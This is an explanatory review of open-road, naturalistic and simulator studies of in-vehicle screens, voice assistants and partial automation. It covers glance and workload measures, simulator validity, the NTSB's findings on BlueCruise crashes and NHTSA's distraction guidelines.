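# Open-Road and Naturalistic Driving Studies of In-Vehicle AI and Automation

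## What open-road driving studies are and what they test

In an open-road driving study, researchers measure how people drive on public roads in real traffic. They do this largely to evaluate the touchscreens, voice assistants and steering systems that carmakers now build into ordinary cars. Some studies are scripted road experiments, in which the driver follows a set route and does set tasks, usually with an experimenter in the car. Others are naturalistic driving studies, which record people's ordinary trips for weeks or months, with no experimenter aboard and no set tasks.

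Much of what researchers test is part of the human-machine interface (HMI), meaning the screens, buttons, sounds, voice and steering-wheel signals through which a car and its driver communicate. The HMI includes an assistant's spoken answers and the chime that sounds when a driver has looked away for too long.

*Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) examined whether talking to Gemini Live makes a driver less safe. Gemini Live is Google's conversational assistant and runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In Bowie, Maryland, the researchers recruited 32 drivers to reach a target of 24. The drivers talked to the assistant, made hands-free phone calls, followed a map on the screen, and did mental arithmetic while memorising words. By the study's measures, talking to the assistant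 took about as much mental effort as a phone call, more than following the map, and less than the arithmetic and memory task. Glances at the screen were short, and the researchers concluded that their findings support using such assistants in cars. Exponent, the consultancy that ran the experiment, says Google engaged it for the work, and two of the five authors are Google employees.

The experiment leaves much of the question unanswered. A couple of dozen drivers on one route of about 70 minutes will almost never crash, so the researchers had to infer safety from glances and mental load. The route avoided highways and had no speed limit above 45 mph. The drivers talked to the assistant when an experimenter asked them to, but on their own they might have waited for a quiet stretch of road.

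Recordings of ordinary trips capture that kind of choice. Monk and colleagues cite a series of naturalistic studies that found no increase in crashes or near-crashes when drivers talked by phone or with a passenger, even though experiments consistently find that conversation slows drivers' reactions. Drivers may compensate, for instance by slowing down or by pausing the conversation during a difficult manoeuvre. But the drivers in those recordings were talking to other people, not to an AI system. They also chose when to talk, so it is hard to tell whether talking is harmless or whether drivers talk when the driving is easy.

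Hands-free steering poses the same problem, and people have died in crashes involving it. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E running Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) struck a stationary Honda on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal accident investigator, examined this crash and another in Philadelphia. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), attributes the San Antonio crash to a driver who relied too much on the automation and was distracted, probably by the navigation display. Investigators can establish in some detail how such a failure happens, but not how often, because nobody counts the trips that equally inattentive drivers finish without crashing. The NTSB also found that carmakers learn of such crashes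 late and report them inconsistently, so the federal counts are probably incomplete.

### Who is driving: the levels of automation

Whether a long look at a screen is a lapse depends on whether the driver has to watch the road. The usual way to describe the driver's role is by the six levels of driving automation defined by SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body. *Levels of Automation*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, explains the same levels in plain language for the public.

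| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings and momentary help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Drives and supervises at all times |
| 3 | Drives, under limited conditions | Takes over when the car requests it |
| 4 | Drives, under limited conditions | Rides |
| 5 | Drives, under all conditions | Rides |

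BlueCruise is a Level 2, or partial automation, system. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver has to watch the road the whole time, notice hazards and step in when the system fails. Its hands-required mode and its hands-free mode, which is available only on certain mapped highways, are both Level 2. In both modes, a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes as part of the driver monitoring system, a set of sensors that check whether the driver is paying attention and trigger warnings if not.

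The driver's supervision matters because, above 65 mph, the Ford's cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this design to avoid false alarms, such as sudden braking for a sign or a bridge. Avoiding a stationary car in the lane is therefore largely up to the driver, unless a separate emergency system intervenes.

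At Level 3, the car does all of the driving under limited conditions. The driver may look away but must stay available and take over on request. Researchers call the change from automated to manual control a takeover, whether the car or the driver starts it. Studies of Level 2 systems have to measure whether drivers keep watching the road as they should, and studies of Level 3 systems how long drivers who were free to look away need before they are actually in control again.

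Emergency features don't fit neatly into this scheme. The chart puts warnings and momentary help at Level 0, but the full standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), excludes systems that only warn, because they do none of the driving. Under the standard, a car with any level of automation may also have crash-avoidance features. In the Fords that crashed, a driver could turn off automatic emergency braking and still use BlueCruise. These boundaries may change, because the international edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due to be revised.

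### Methods, from most control to most realism

In a driving simulator, a researcher can safely send the same pedestrian into the road at the same moment for every driver. But drivers face no real danger and the simulator doesn't feel like a real car, so it is uncertain whether the conditions would rank in the same order on the road (relative validity) or give the same values (absolute validity). A test track allows a real car with real braking distances, but it excludes the public and therefore the ordinary traffic in which a driver has to find time for a phone call.

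In scripted road experiments, people drive in real traffic while doing set tasks, so a researcher can compare the same drivers with and without a given task. The experimenter cannot stage an emergency, and drivers may behave more carefully than usual with a stranger in the car.

Naturalistic studies record driving without an experimenter in the car. *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) captured severe drowsiness, impairment, aggressive driving and traffic violations, all of which people tend to suppress when someone is watching. But the researcher does not decide who uses a feature or where, so if drivers who use it crash less, the reason may be the feature, the roads on which they use it, or the sort of people they are.

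Crash records document actual crashes and cover far more driving than any research team could film. But they begin only after the harm has occurred, omit unreported collisions, and contain little about the seconds before impact, because drivers forget those seconds, are in shock, or have reasons to hide what they were doing.

Dingus and colleagues described their method as filling the gap between experiments and crash records. They objected to simulators and test tracks partly because the results rest on an "unproven safety surrogate", a measure that stands in for crashes without proof that it predicts them. The same objection applies to scripted road experiments and is relevant to each of the measures that follow.

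### The basic measures

The simplest measure is the length of a single glance away from the road. Guidelines from NHTSA and from the US carmakers' association, then called the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, both set the upper limit at two seconds. A car travelling at the speed of the Ford in San Antonio covers about 67 metres in that time. In Bowie the average glance at the screen lasted between 0.5 and 0.7 seconds, depending on the task, but a few glances could still have been long.

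Total eyes-off-road time is the summed length of all glances away from the road during one task. NHTSA's limit is 12 seconds and the Alliance's is 20. The total includes repeated short glances that a limit on single glances would allow. For example, BlueCruise gave its first distraction warning after five continuous seconds of looking away, and even a brief look at the road reset the timer, so a driver could repeatedly look away for less than five seconds at a time without getting a warning.

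Long tasks score badly on total time looking at the screen, almost regardless of how the driver behaves. Monk and colleagues chose map-following as the task closest to just driving, and it added up to 16.5 seconds of looking at the screen over five minutes. An extended conversation with Gemini Live, which took a little over two minutes, added up to 10.1 seconds. Monk and colleagues acknowledge that no one has tied this total directly to crash risk. NHTSA wrote its limits for tasks that drivers do by hand and eye and has published none for voice tasks, so researchers use the existing limits because they have nothing better.

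Neither glance measure detects a driver who stares straight ahead while thinking about something else. For that, researchers use the detection response task (DRT), which tests mental load by having the driver press a switch at each small signal. Slow or missed presses indicate higher load. In Bowie, a device on the driver's collarbone vibrated for one second, then again after a random pause of two to four seconds, and the driver responded by pressing a switch strapped to a finger. A press between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds after the signal began counted as a hit, and anything else counted as a miss.

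Drivers missed 29 per cent of the signals while following the map, 43 to 45 per cent while talking to Gemini Live or on the phone, and 52 per cent during the memory task. The authors concede that the test separates easy tasks from hard ones well but does not distinguish well between tasks in the middle. Gemini Live and the phone call both fall in the middle, so their near-identical scores are weaker evidence of equal load than they look.

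Time-to-collision describes the traffic situation. It is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, that is, the number of seconds until impact if neither vehicle changes speed or course:

time-to-collision = distance ÷ (own speed − speed of the vehicle ahead)

For the Ford in San Antonio, a stationary car 100 metres ahead was three seconds away. When two cars travel at the same speed, the formula gives no finite answer, however close they are. Analysts therefore also use headway, which is the gap divided by the following car's own speed. Beale and Ali (2025), in *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle System Development*, calculated both measures for every tenth of a second in which forward radar data showed a vehicle ahead.

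A near-crash is an event in which only a rapid evasive manoeuvre prevented a crash. Dingus and colleagues required a manoeuvre close to the vehicle's limits, and they counted evasive action by other road users as well as by the driver under study. They used sensor data to find candidates, such as braking at 0.76 g, a very hard stop. Trained staff then had to watch the video, because a car's motion in a near-crash was often virtually identical to its motion in harmless driving, and software could not reliably tell them apart. The review is worthwhile because near-crashes are common; the team reported about 15 for every crash. Researchers who use near-crashes to study crashes assume that the two come about in much the same way.

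### From the 100-Car Study to partial automation

The 100-Car Study was the first large-scale project to collect naturalistic driving data. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran it, with NHTSA as a main sponsor, and the April 2006 report covers work from August 2001 to March 2005. The team fitted cameras and sensors to 100 cars around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, 78 of them privately owned. It recorded each car for 12 to 13 months within an 18-month period. Virginia Tech (2005) lists 109 primary drivers. Relatives and friends who also drove the cars brought the total number of drivers to 241.

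The recordings cover about 2 million miles and almost 43,000 hours of driving. They contain 82 crashes, only 15 of which were reported to police. The study counted any contact that measurably transferred energy, at any speed, as a crash. Even with this broad definition, 82 is a small number for estimating risks, and Dingus and colleagues treated the project as a pilot for a larger study that might capture about 2,000 crashes.

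The larger study came from the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), which Congress authorised in 2005. Its official account, the Transportation Research Board's *Naturalistic Driving Study*, appeared in 2015. Data collection ran from October 2010 to late 2013 at six sites: Buffalo, Tampa, Seattle, Durham in North Carolina, Bloomington in Indiana and State College in Pennsylvania. The study included 3,362 vehicles, and 3,092 primary drivers stayed in it for at least four months.

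Sources disagree on the size of the resulting collection. The 2015 report gives about 50 million miles. The Transportation Research Board elsewhere gives about 35 million miles and 5.4 million trips, with 1,541 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods*, a paper on the study's design, gives more than 32 million miles, over 1,900 crashes and 6,900 near-crashes. Beale and Ali had 34.4 million miles of data, so the 50 million figure looks too high. The event counts are harder to reconcile. SHRP 2's crash scale runs from airbag deployments down to tyre strikes, so a crash rate from these data means little unless the analyst states which events it includes.

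SHRP 2 stopped recording in 2013, before drivers had BlueCruise or any assistant built on a large language model. At least a third of its vehicles dated from 2008 or earlier. Its data can show what happens when people talk on the phone or reach for something on the seat, but to study newer systems, researchers have had to collect new data in cars with partial automation. MIT AgeLab's *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research* describes one such study, by Pnina Gershon of the AgeLab and Alex Mueller of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. They examined how drivers adapt to partial automation by finding "windows of opportunity" for activities other than driving. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy cited their work at the board's meeting on the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes.

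## Simulators and test tracks: how well their results carry over to the road

Collecting new data on public roads is slow, so researchers often test a new screen, warning or assistant in a driving simulator first. *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance* (Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual reasons: a simulator lets researchers control the whole scene, create dangerous situations, repeat them identically, record a great deal of data, and save money.

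Danger is the most persuasive of these reasons, because researchers cannot stage some hazards on a public road. In *Replicating Test Track Protocols in a Simulator*, Brown, Marshall and colleagues used one such hazard, putting drivers in much the same position as the Ford driver in San Antonio. Each driver followed another car at 35 mph while reading numbers off a display at right angles to the line of sight. While the driver was looking at the numbers, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car.

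Even mild distraction is difficult to test on the road. Large, Pampel and colleagues (2023), in *A validation study of a fixed-based, medium fidelity driving simulator*, asked people to use a touchscreen on the M1, a British motorway. To get approval, they left out buttons smaller than 2.4 cm and groups of more than four buttons, because earlier work suggested that such designs could draw single glances of over two seconds. Validating a simulator against road driving therefore tends to exclude the most distracting designs, which are the ones a carmaker would most want to identify.

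Researchers can also use a simulator to test features that no car has yet. For *Behavioural Validity of Driving Simulators for Prototype HMI Evaluation*, Spyridakos, Merat and colleagues (2020) ran an imitation of a Jaguar Land Rover prototype interface on an iPad fixed to the dashboard. The iPad was not connected to the vehicle, so a software fault could not affect the driving.

Simulators vary in how much money they save. Brown and colleagues used one of the most advanced in the world, a 24-foot dome at the University of Iowa that holds an entire car and moves across 400 square metres. Other teams use a desk, a monitor and a steering wheel. In *Comparing Truck Driving Performance in a Simulator and Instrumented Vehicle*, Hanowski, Morgan and colleagues note that simulators save fuel, reduce vehicle wear and avoid delays from bad weather, but need maintenance and trained staff, and make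 some people ill.

### The touchscreen study and its 41.9 per cent

*Touchscreens in Motion* (Shen, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a widely reported experiment from the University of Washington and the Toyota Research Institute, used one of the simpler set-ups. Sixteen people sat at a steering wheel and pedals in front of a 38-inch monitor. They drove through a virtual town with no other cars or pedestrians while touching a series of circles on a 12.4-inch tablet to their right. In some runs they also heard a number every 2.5 seconds and had to repeat it, the one before it, or the one before that.

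Drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds per touch on the screen, about twice the 0.56 seconds taken by a separate group of eight people who were not driving. When drivers also did the hardest memory task, their average look away from the road fell from 1.21 to 0.89 seconds, and the share of looks longer than two seconds fell from 16 to 7 per cent. Shen and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign of safer driving, because the drivers had less attention to spare and got less done with each look.

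The experiment became known for another figure, the 41.9 per cent increase in "lateral driving deviation" that its abstract reports when drivers used the touchscreen. Frank (2026), in *Hey! Pay Attention! Drivers Find Multitasking Tough When Using Touchscreens, Says Study*, an article on the motoring site Jalopnik, wrote that drivers weaved 41.9 per cent more. The paper's results section doesn't support that. Drivers' average distance from the centreline rose by 14 per cent, from 35.5 to 40.6 cm. The 41.9 per cent increase was in the standard deviation printed beside each average, which rose from 8.6 to 12.2 cm. On the usual reading, that standard deviation measures how much the 16 drivers differed from one another, not how much any of them weaved.

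The 14 per cent increase is statistically significant, and it is reasonable to think touchscreens make drivers drift. According to the University of Washington's *Drivers struggle to multitask when using dashboard touch screens, study finds* (2025), the results could help carmakers design safer screens. But Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator cannot reproduce the complexity or emotional stakes of real driving, so a carmaker would need to know which results would also apply in a real car.

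### Relative and absolute validity

Suppose that a carmaker measures total eyes-off-road time for two menus, with these invented results:

| | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Menu A | 8 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Menu B | 11 seconds | 13 seconds |

Menu A does better in both settings, so the simulator has relative validity. It lacks absolute validity because its values for both menus are two seconds too low. This error doesn't affect a carmaker's choice between the menus, but it matters when checking them against a limit of 12 seconds on the road, because menu B passes in the simulator and fails on the road.

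Researchers disagree about how much relative validity requires. The original definition requires only that conditions rank in the same order in the simulator and on the road. Klüver and colleagues also require equal differences between conditions, as in the table, where menu B takes three seconds longer in both settings. If menu B took 20 seconds on the road, the simulator results would still show which menu is better, but they would greatly understate the difference.

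One way to avoid the problem with limits is to set them in the simulator. Large and colleagues note that NHTSA's distraction guidelines do this by comparing a new task with a standard reference task. But a limit set for a simulator may not be right for the road, so applying it to results from real cars requires the same caution.

A simulator can also be valid for one measure or task but not another. For example, it may give accurate glance times for drivers using a radio but misleading braking distances. Confirming validity in every case would mean repeating every simulator experiment on the road, which would defeat the purpose of having a simulator. In practice, researchers rely on a modest number of direct comparisons and assume that a simulator valid for one task is valid for similar ones.

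### Glances and interface tasks

Glances have the best record. Large and colleagues had 19 people drive on the M1 and another 19 drive in a simulator built from a real Audi TT inside a wide curved screen. The drivers heard a word and pressed the button showing its first two letters, with either one button or four on the screen. On the motorway a researcher sat beside the driver with a second set of pedals and started a task only when no other vehicle was near. The averages, per button press except for speed, were:

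| | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Glances away from the road | 1.76 | 1.83 |
| Longest glance | 0.97 seconds | 1.11 seconds |
| Total glance time | 1.17 seconds | 1.50 seconds |
| Speed | 62.4 mph | 55.1 mph |

The simulator understated total glance time by more than a fifth, but the differences between designs went in the same direction as on the road. In both settings, four buttons took more looking than one, and small buttons took more than large ones. Large and colleagues conclude that the simulator has good relative validity, which is true under the original definition. Average glance length fails the stricter definition, however, because the simulator exaggerated the effect of adding buttons. Glances at a single button were longer on the motorway, while glances at four buttons were longer in the simulator.

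Spyridakos and colleagues reported a closer match between simulator and test track. Eleven people drove in a simulator at the University of Leeds, and eleven others drove a Range Rover on the Jaguar Land Rover track that the simulator copied. The tasks were switching on a seat massage, calling a contact and finding a song. The researchers found no significant difference between simulator and track in how long a task took or how many glances it needed, and the three tasks ranked in the same order in both, a result they call absolute validity.

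That conclusion is weak because each group had only eleven people, and a study that small can easily miss a real difference, as Spyridakos and colleagues caution. Klüver and colleagues, with about 50 people in each setting, found that tasks took significantly longer in all five of their simulators than on the road. The Leeds results also hint at a difference in long glances at the screen, where a difference would matter most. At least nine of the eleven simulator drivers looked at the screen for more than two seconds at least once, but only three of the eleven on the track did. The comparison is not quite fair, because each simulator driver did roughly twice as many tasks, and so had more chances to take a long look, and the two groups used different eye-tracking equipment.

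The method of measuring gaze can affect results more than the setting does. Brown and colleagues measured how many seconds drivers were from hitting the stationary car when they finally looked up. The average was 1.03 seconds on a test track. In the simulator, it was 1.16 seconds when staff judged gaze from video and 0.44 seconds when an eye tracker measured it. The gap between the eye-tracker and track figures came largely from the measurement method, but anyone comparing only those two would have attributed it to the simulator.

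Larger studies support the basic finding about glances. In *Assessing Driving Simulator Validity*, McWilliams, Ward and colleagues (2018) analysed data from 72 people who dialled a contact by hand or by voice, either in a simulator or in one of two cars on the highway. The dialling method affected total eyes-off-road time, average glance length and the number of long glances in much the same way in the simulator and in the cars. Klüver and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of three ways to enter an address, in which glances and task times matched closely enough to count as absolute validity.

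A simulator can therefore usually show which of two interfaces demands more looking, but it is less reliable on how much more. The error has no consistent direction, so no single correction factor can convert simulator times to road times: drivers took longer glances on the M1 than in the Nottingham simulator, while the Leeds data suggest the opposite. The Washington experiment's finding that drivers took shorter looks under the added mental load of the memory task is thus more likely to hold on the road than its finding that 16 per cent of looks exceeded two seconds. The comparisons covered buttons, menus and dialling, but not open-ended conversation with an assistant such as Gemini Live.

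### Lane keeping, speed and following distance

Measures of how people control the car carry over less well. Klüver and colleagues, most of whom worked for the carmaker Daimler, ran the largest comparison, with 310 participants. Of these, 53 drove a Mercedes S-Class on a German autobahn and the rest drove in one of five simulators. Everyone tried to stay 50 metres behind a car travelling at 90 km/h and did 20 short tasks, such as tuning a radio or entering an address. Two of the simulators tilted and shifted the cabin to imitate acceleration (moving-base), and the other three stood still (fixed-base).

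Drivers wandered within the lane about as much in the moving-base simulators as on the autobahn, but considerably more in the fixed-base simulators. They also varied their following distance about twice as much in the fixed-base simulators as on the road, and only slightly more in the moving-base ones.

Klüver and colleagues nonetheless found relative validity in all five simulators, because the differences between tasks stayed nearly the same. A task that made drivers wander more on the autobahn also did so in the cheapest simulator. This offers some support for using lane keeping to compare interfaces, but it doesn't fully extend to the Washington result, because Shen and colleagues compared using a touchscreen with just driving rather than with another task.

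Older women wandered more than everyone else in the fixed-base simulators, but age and sex made little difference on the autobahn or in the moving-base simulators. A carmaker that tested only in a fixed-base simulator might have concluded that its menus were unsafe for older women, when the simulator had caused the difference.

Jamson and Jamson (2010), in *The validity of a low cost simulator*, found a similar pattern when they compared two simulators. Drivers in the cheaper one steered more erratically and spent more time close behind the car ahead. Jamson and Jamson suggest that its narrower view and the poorer feel of its controls may be responsible, but they still recommend cheap simulators for early design work.

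Unlike most researchers, Hanowski and colleagues tested the same people in both settings. They used identical equipment to record 65 trainee drivers of articulated trucks in a real truck and in a simulator. The trainees left their lane 0.48 times a minute in the simulator and 0.19 times a minute on the road. The simulator rate was about 2.5 times the road rate, or about 150 per cent greater, not the "250% greater" reported in the paper.

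One driver accounts for much of that 2.5 ratio, so it is a poor guide to how much worse a typical trainee drove in the simulator. This driver, from the group that had trained mostly in the simulator, left the lane 7.56 times a minute during the simulator test, while the group's average was 0.47. Without that driver, the group's average would have been about 0.23, close to its 0.21 on the road. The average for all trainees in the simulator would have been about 0.36, still nearly twice the road rate. The reported difference between simulator and road was also significant in a test that is less sensitive to extreme values.

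Because Hanowski and colleagues tested the same people in both settings, they could also check whether good drivers in the simulator were good drivers on the road. They found little evidence of this. Of the 13 aspects of driving that examiners scored in both settings, only general driving, which includes shifting and steering, correlated significantly in both training groups. On the reversing test, trainees who had learned in a real truck averaged 97 per cent in the truck and 61 per cent in the simulator. They conclude that a simulator may be unsuitable for testing drivers. However, trainees who had done more than half their practice in the simulator scored as well in a real truck as those who had never used it.

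Simulators also do poorly at reproducing how steadily drivers hold their speed. In Leeds, drivers' speed varied much more in the simulator than on the track, and Spyridakos and colleagues could not establish even relative validity. McWilliams and colleagues also found that their measure of speed variation gave different results in the simulator and in real cars, although glances matched well.

### Warnings, takeovers and usability

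The evidence on collision warnings began with two studies from the same US research programme, both published in 2011, that gave conflicting results. In a simulator, drivers reacted faster when warned by a brief pulse of the brakes or by a sound combined with a head-up display. On a test track, a device that tightened the seat belt helped, but a visual alert and a beeping sound did not.

Brown and colleagues tried to find out why by repeating the track experiment in the Iowa simulator as exactly as they could. They used the same following distance and number-reading task, and a similar system of bonus payments. Drivers heard a beep, felt the seat belt tighten, or got no warning. The timing of events closely matched the track, with the stationary car 2.12 seconds away when the warning was due, compared with 2.06 seconds on the track. Drivers in the simulator looked away and looked back sooner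 than those on the track, so they spent about as long looking at the numbers.

Brown and colleagues conclude that a carefully matched simulator can replicate a track experiment. If so, the earlier contradiction may have had more to do with differences in procedure than with simulators themselves. The evidence is thin, though, because only 36 drivers completed the experiment, spread over three warning conditions and two simulated routes. Another 20 were left out of the analysis, mostly because they were too far from the car ahead or were not looking away when the event began. The study also did not repeat the visual alert, so it is still unknown whether a warning light that works in a simulator also works in a real car.

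Eriksson (2017), in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, examined how long people take to hand control to the car and to take it back. One group drove in a simulator, and another drove a Tesla Model S on public roads using Autopilot, a form of partial automation. The distributions of times in the two groups correlated strongly, both for handing over control and for taking it back, and Eriksson concluded that the simulator was a valid tool for this research.

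The correlation shows only that the two sets of times have a similar pattern. It would be just as strong if every change of control had taken twice as long in the Tesla. Because the two groups were different people, it also cannot show that someone who reacts quickly in a simulator reacts quickly on the road. The drivers were watching the road when the request came and faced no emergency, so the comparison has little bearing on the dispute over how fast drivers can take over in a crisis.

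Usability ratings follow the same pattern as glances. In *Usability Assessments in User Studies on Human-Machine Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, a thesis from the Technical University of Munich, Albers (2024) tested displays for Level 3 automation in a static simulator and then in a car on a test track, with an otherwise identical procedure. The results suggested relative but not absolute validity. Albers expects problems that appear in the simulator to be more pronounced on the track. Designers can therefore use a simulator to find flaws, but they should take even mild complaints seriously.

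*Comparison of Real and Simulated Driving for a Static Driving Simulator* also describes a case where simulator results overstated a technology's benefits. A traffic-light assistant that helps drivers catch a run of green lights reduced speeding and fuel use in both the simulator and real traffic, but the reductions were smaller in real traffic.

The Leeds, Iowa and Munich experiments compared simulators with test tracks, which had no ordinary traffic, rather than with public roads. Jaguar Land Rover's safety rules also barred drivers in the Leeds experiment from doing tasks in the curves. A simulator that matches a track might still differ from the road in the same ways the track does.

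### Why the results differ

Missing motion is the explanation researchers have tested most directly. Drivers can feel a real car brake or drift, but in a fixed-base simulator they have to rely on sight, sound and the feel of the controls. The better lane keeping in Daimler's moving-base simulators fits this explanation. But those simulators also showed a 360-degree view, compared with 82 to 220 degrees in the fixed-base ones, so the wider view may explain part of the difference.

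Spyridakos and colleagues ran a cleaner test by having the same drivers use the same simulator with the motion on and off. Task times and glance counts matched the track in both conditions, and speed variation was too high in both, so motion did not change their conclusions about validity. Motion may therefore matter more for steering than for looking at a screen, or the Leeds set-up, which used only part of the simulator's motion system, may have done too little to help. More motion is not always better, though. Klüver and colleagues cite experiments on sideways motion in which people drove best, or found the drive most realistic, when the simulator reproduced only 60 to 70 per cent of the real forces.

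Some researchers have also proposed that moving-base simulators give better results only because they cause less simulator sickness, a form of motion sickness. Klüver and colleagues measured sickness with a questionnaire after each drive. People with more symptoms took longer over the tasks and kept a less steady distance from the car ahead, but they kept their lane as well as anyone else. One moving-base simulator also made people about as ill as the best fixed-base one, with average scores of 20.5 and 19.4, yet lane keeping was realistic only in the moving one. Sickness may therefore explain some of the slower and less steady performance, but it is a poor explanation for why drivers wandered in their lane.

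Simulator sickness can also distort results by removing drivers from the sample, leaving those who tolerate simulators. Hanowski and colleagues left some data out of their analyses because of sickness. The Leeds team replaced one driver who felt ill and excluded another who, on video, looked drowsy and seemed to have a dry mouth.

Drivers may need longer to get used to a simulator than an experiment gives them. In two of the three fixed-base simulators at Daimler, lane keeping improved significantly between the first and last task of a drive of about 35 minutes, so those drivers were still learning while the researchers were measuring. One group of the truck trainees had far more practice, with 32 hours in the simulator. Hanowski and colleagues report that this group left its lane in the simulator as often as the group with no simulator training. Without the one extreme driver, however, the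 practised group's rate is about half that of the other group. Excluding a driver after the fact does not prove that practice helped, but these data cannot rule out a benefit.

Expectation is harder to deal with. People who volunteer for a driving experiment may suspect that something is about to happen and watch for it. Brown and colleagues told their drivers that the study was about keeping a steady distance, and revealed the stationary car only once, in the last of four similar stretches. That should reduce suspicion, but they had no forewarned group for comparison. None of the other comparisons varied what drivers expected either.

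People in Large and colleagues' simulator drove faster than those on the M1 but took shorter looks at the screen. The most common objection to simulators is that nobody can get hurt in one, which seems to imply that people will both drive faster and look away for longer. The researchers therefore think their drivers still behaved as if the risk were real, and misjudged their speed because they could not feel it. That is plausible, though slower traffic in the inside lane of the M1 could also have held the motorway drivers back. Large and colleagues also mention a simulator experiment in which drivers slowed down most near pedestrian refuges, as though the virtual pedestrians could be hurt.

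None of these studies tested the effect of danger by itself, and none compared more than two of the three settings (simulator, test track and open road). A test track could help isolate that effect if a team ran the same task in all three. The difference between the simulator and track results would mostly show the effect of the real car, and the difference between the track and road results would mostly show the effect of real traffic and real risk.

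## Scripted experiments on public roads

Scripted road experiments put drivers in real traffic, which simulators and test tracks leave out. The car is also moving, which affects how long tasks take. In *Assessing the visual and cognitive demands of in-vehicle information systems*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2019) report from their earlier tests that driving adds a roughly constant amount of time to a spoken command, compared with giving it in a parked car. With a touchscreen, driving adds more time to longer tasks, so it can make a slightly slow menu very slow.

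### One experiment, step by step

Strayer and colleagues tested the built-in screens, controls and voice commands of 40 cars from 2017 and 2018. Most of the team worked at the University of Utah, and a co-author worked at the American Automobile Association (AAA), whose Foundation for Traffic Safety had published earlier work by the group. The team recruited 120 drivers aged 21 to 36 and tested 24 in each car. Drivers could try more than one car, and one person tried 24 cars.

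The route was a two-mile residential street with a 25 mph limit, four stop signs and two speed bumps. The researchers chose it because it is easy to drive, which makes the experiment safer and the cars easier to compare, but the same tasks would probably be harder in heavy traffic.

Each driver first drove the street without any tasks while a researcher pointed out hazards. The driver then practised the detection response task and had to complete three tasks without a mistake before starting each new set. The results therefore describe people who have just learned a system rather than people using an unfamiliar one, as in a hire car.

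The researcher sat in the passenger seat and read out an instruction, such as tuning the radio to a particular station. The driver started at the word "go" and said "done" on finishing. The researcher pressed a key at both moments, so that only responses made during the task counted. The next instruction came at least ten seconds later, and the driver did five to 11 tasks along one length of the street. The driver then pulled over, rated the effort involved and drove back using a different control or doing a different kind of task. The researchers varied the order between drivers, so that tiredness or growing skill would not always affect the same task.

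Every driver also drove the street three more times for comparison. The low-load drive had no task except responding to the signals. In one high-load drive, the driver heard a digit every 2.25 seconds and had to say the digit from two places earlier. In the other, the driver had to find and touch the largest circle among more than 20 on a tablet. These drives put different people and cars on one scale:

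cognitive demand = (reaction time during the task − reaction time when just driving) ÷ (reaction time during the digit task − reaction time when just driving)

A score of 0 means the task is no harder than just driving, and 1 means it is as hard as the digit task. The researchers measured reaction times with a vibrating device on the collarbone, as in Bowie. To measure visual demand, they reflected a small light in the windscreen, counted how often drivers missed its change from orange to red, and scaled the result against the circle task in the same way.

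Other teams track the eyes directly. Monk and colleagues did this in Bowie with glasses that recorded drivers' gaze 100 times a second. Software matched the gaze to the car's screen, and experimenters checked the result frame by frame. They counted only looks at the screen, so a glance at the experimenter did not add to the total.

Monk and colleagues left out glances made while the car was coming to a stop. They also dropped whole trials when the driver missed a turn, the assistant lost its connection, or the traffic was unusually difficult, such as when a student driver ahead stopped suddenly in the lane. They replaced each dropped trial with a practice trial from the same drive. The Utah team likewise discarded interrupted tasks. Such exclusions make the tasks easier to compare but remove some of the moments when a distracted driver is most likely to crash.

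### The US distraction guidelines

NHTSA (2013) issued voluntary guidelines for built-in devices that drivers operate by hand and eye. It asks carmakers to block some activities while someone is driving, including typing messages, browsing the internet and watching video. Any other task should require glances of no more than two seconds each and 12 seconds in total. Carmakers can check this in a simulator, or by repeatedly blocking a person's view of the device to see whether the person can finish the task in 1.5-second looks that add up to 12 seconds or less.

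To justify limiting glances, NHTSA relied on an analysis of the 100-Car recordings that linked time spent looking away from the road to crashes and near-crashes. It considered other measures, such as lane keeping, but left them out because none had an established link to crash risk.

The 12-second total is based more on a judgement about what is acceptable. NHTSA's principle was that no task should distract a driver more than tuning a radio by hand. Radio World reported that drivers in NHTSA's tests looked away for a total of 8 to 15.8 seconds while tuning the radios of five vehicles. It also reported that the agency's research supported a limit of 12 seconds instead of the industry's 20. At least one of the radios tested would apparently have failed the 12-second limit. Some commenters objected that NHTSA had not shown that tasks above 12 seconds were less safe, while others wanted stricter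 limits.

A limit on total glance time makes sense for a task such as entering an address. NHTSA's *Guidelines for Reducing Visual-Manual Driver Distraction* define a testable task as a set sequence of steps towards a goal that a driver will normally pursue until it is reached. An open conversation has no set end, so the total glance time keeps growing. Someone who glances at the screen for half a second every ten seconds will reach the 12-second limit after four minutes, despite watching the road 95 per cent of the time. Yet a driver who types for 15 seconds and looks at the road for only four of them will pass, provided no single glance is too long.

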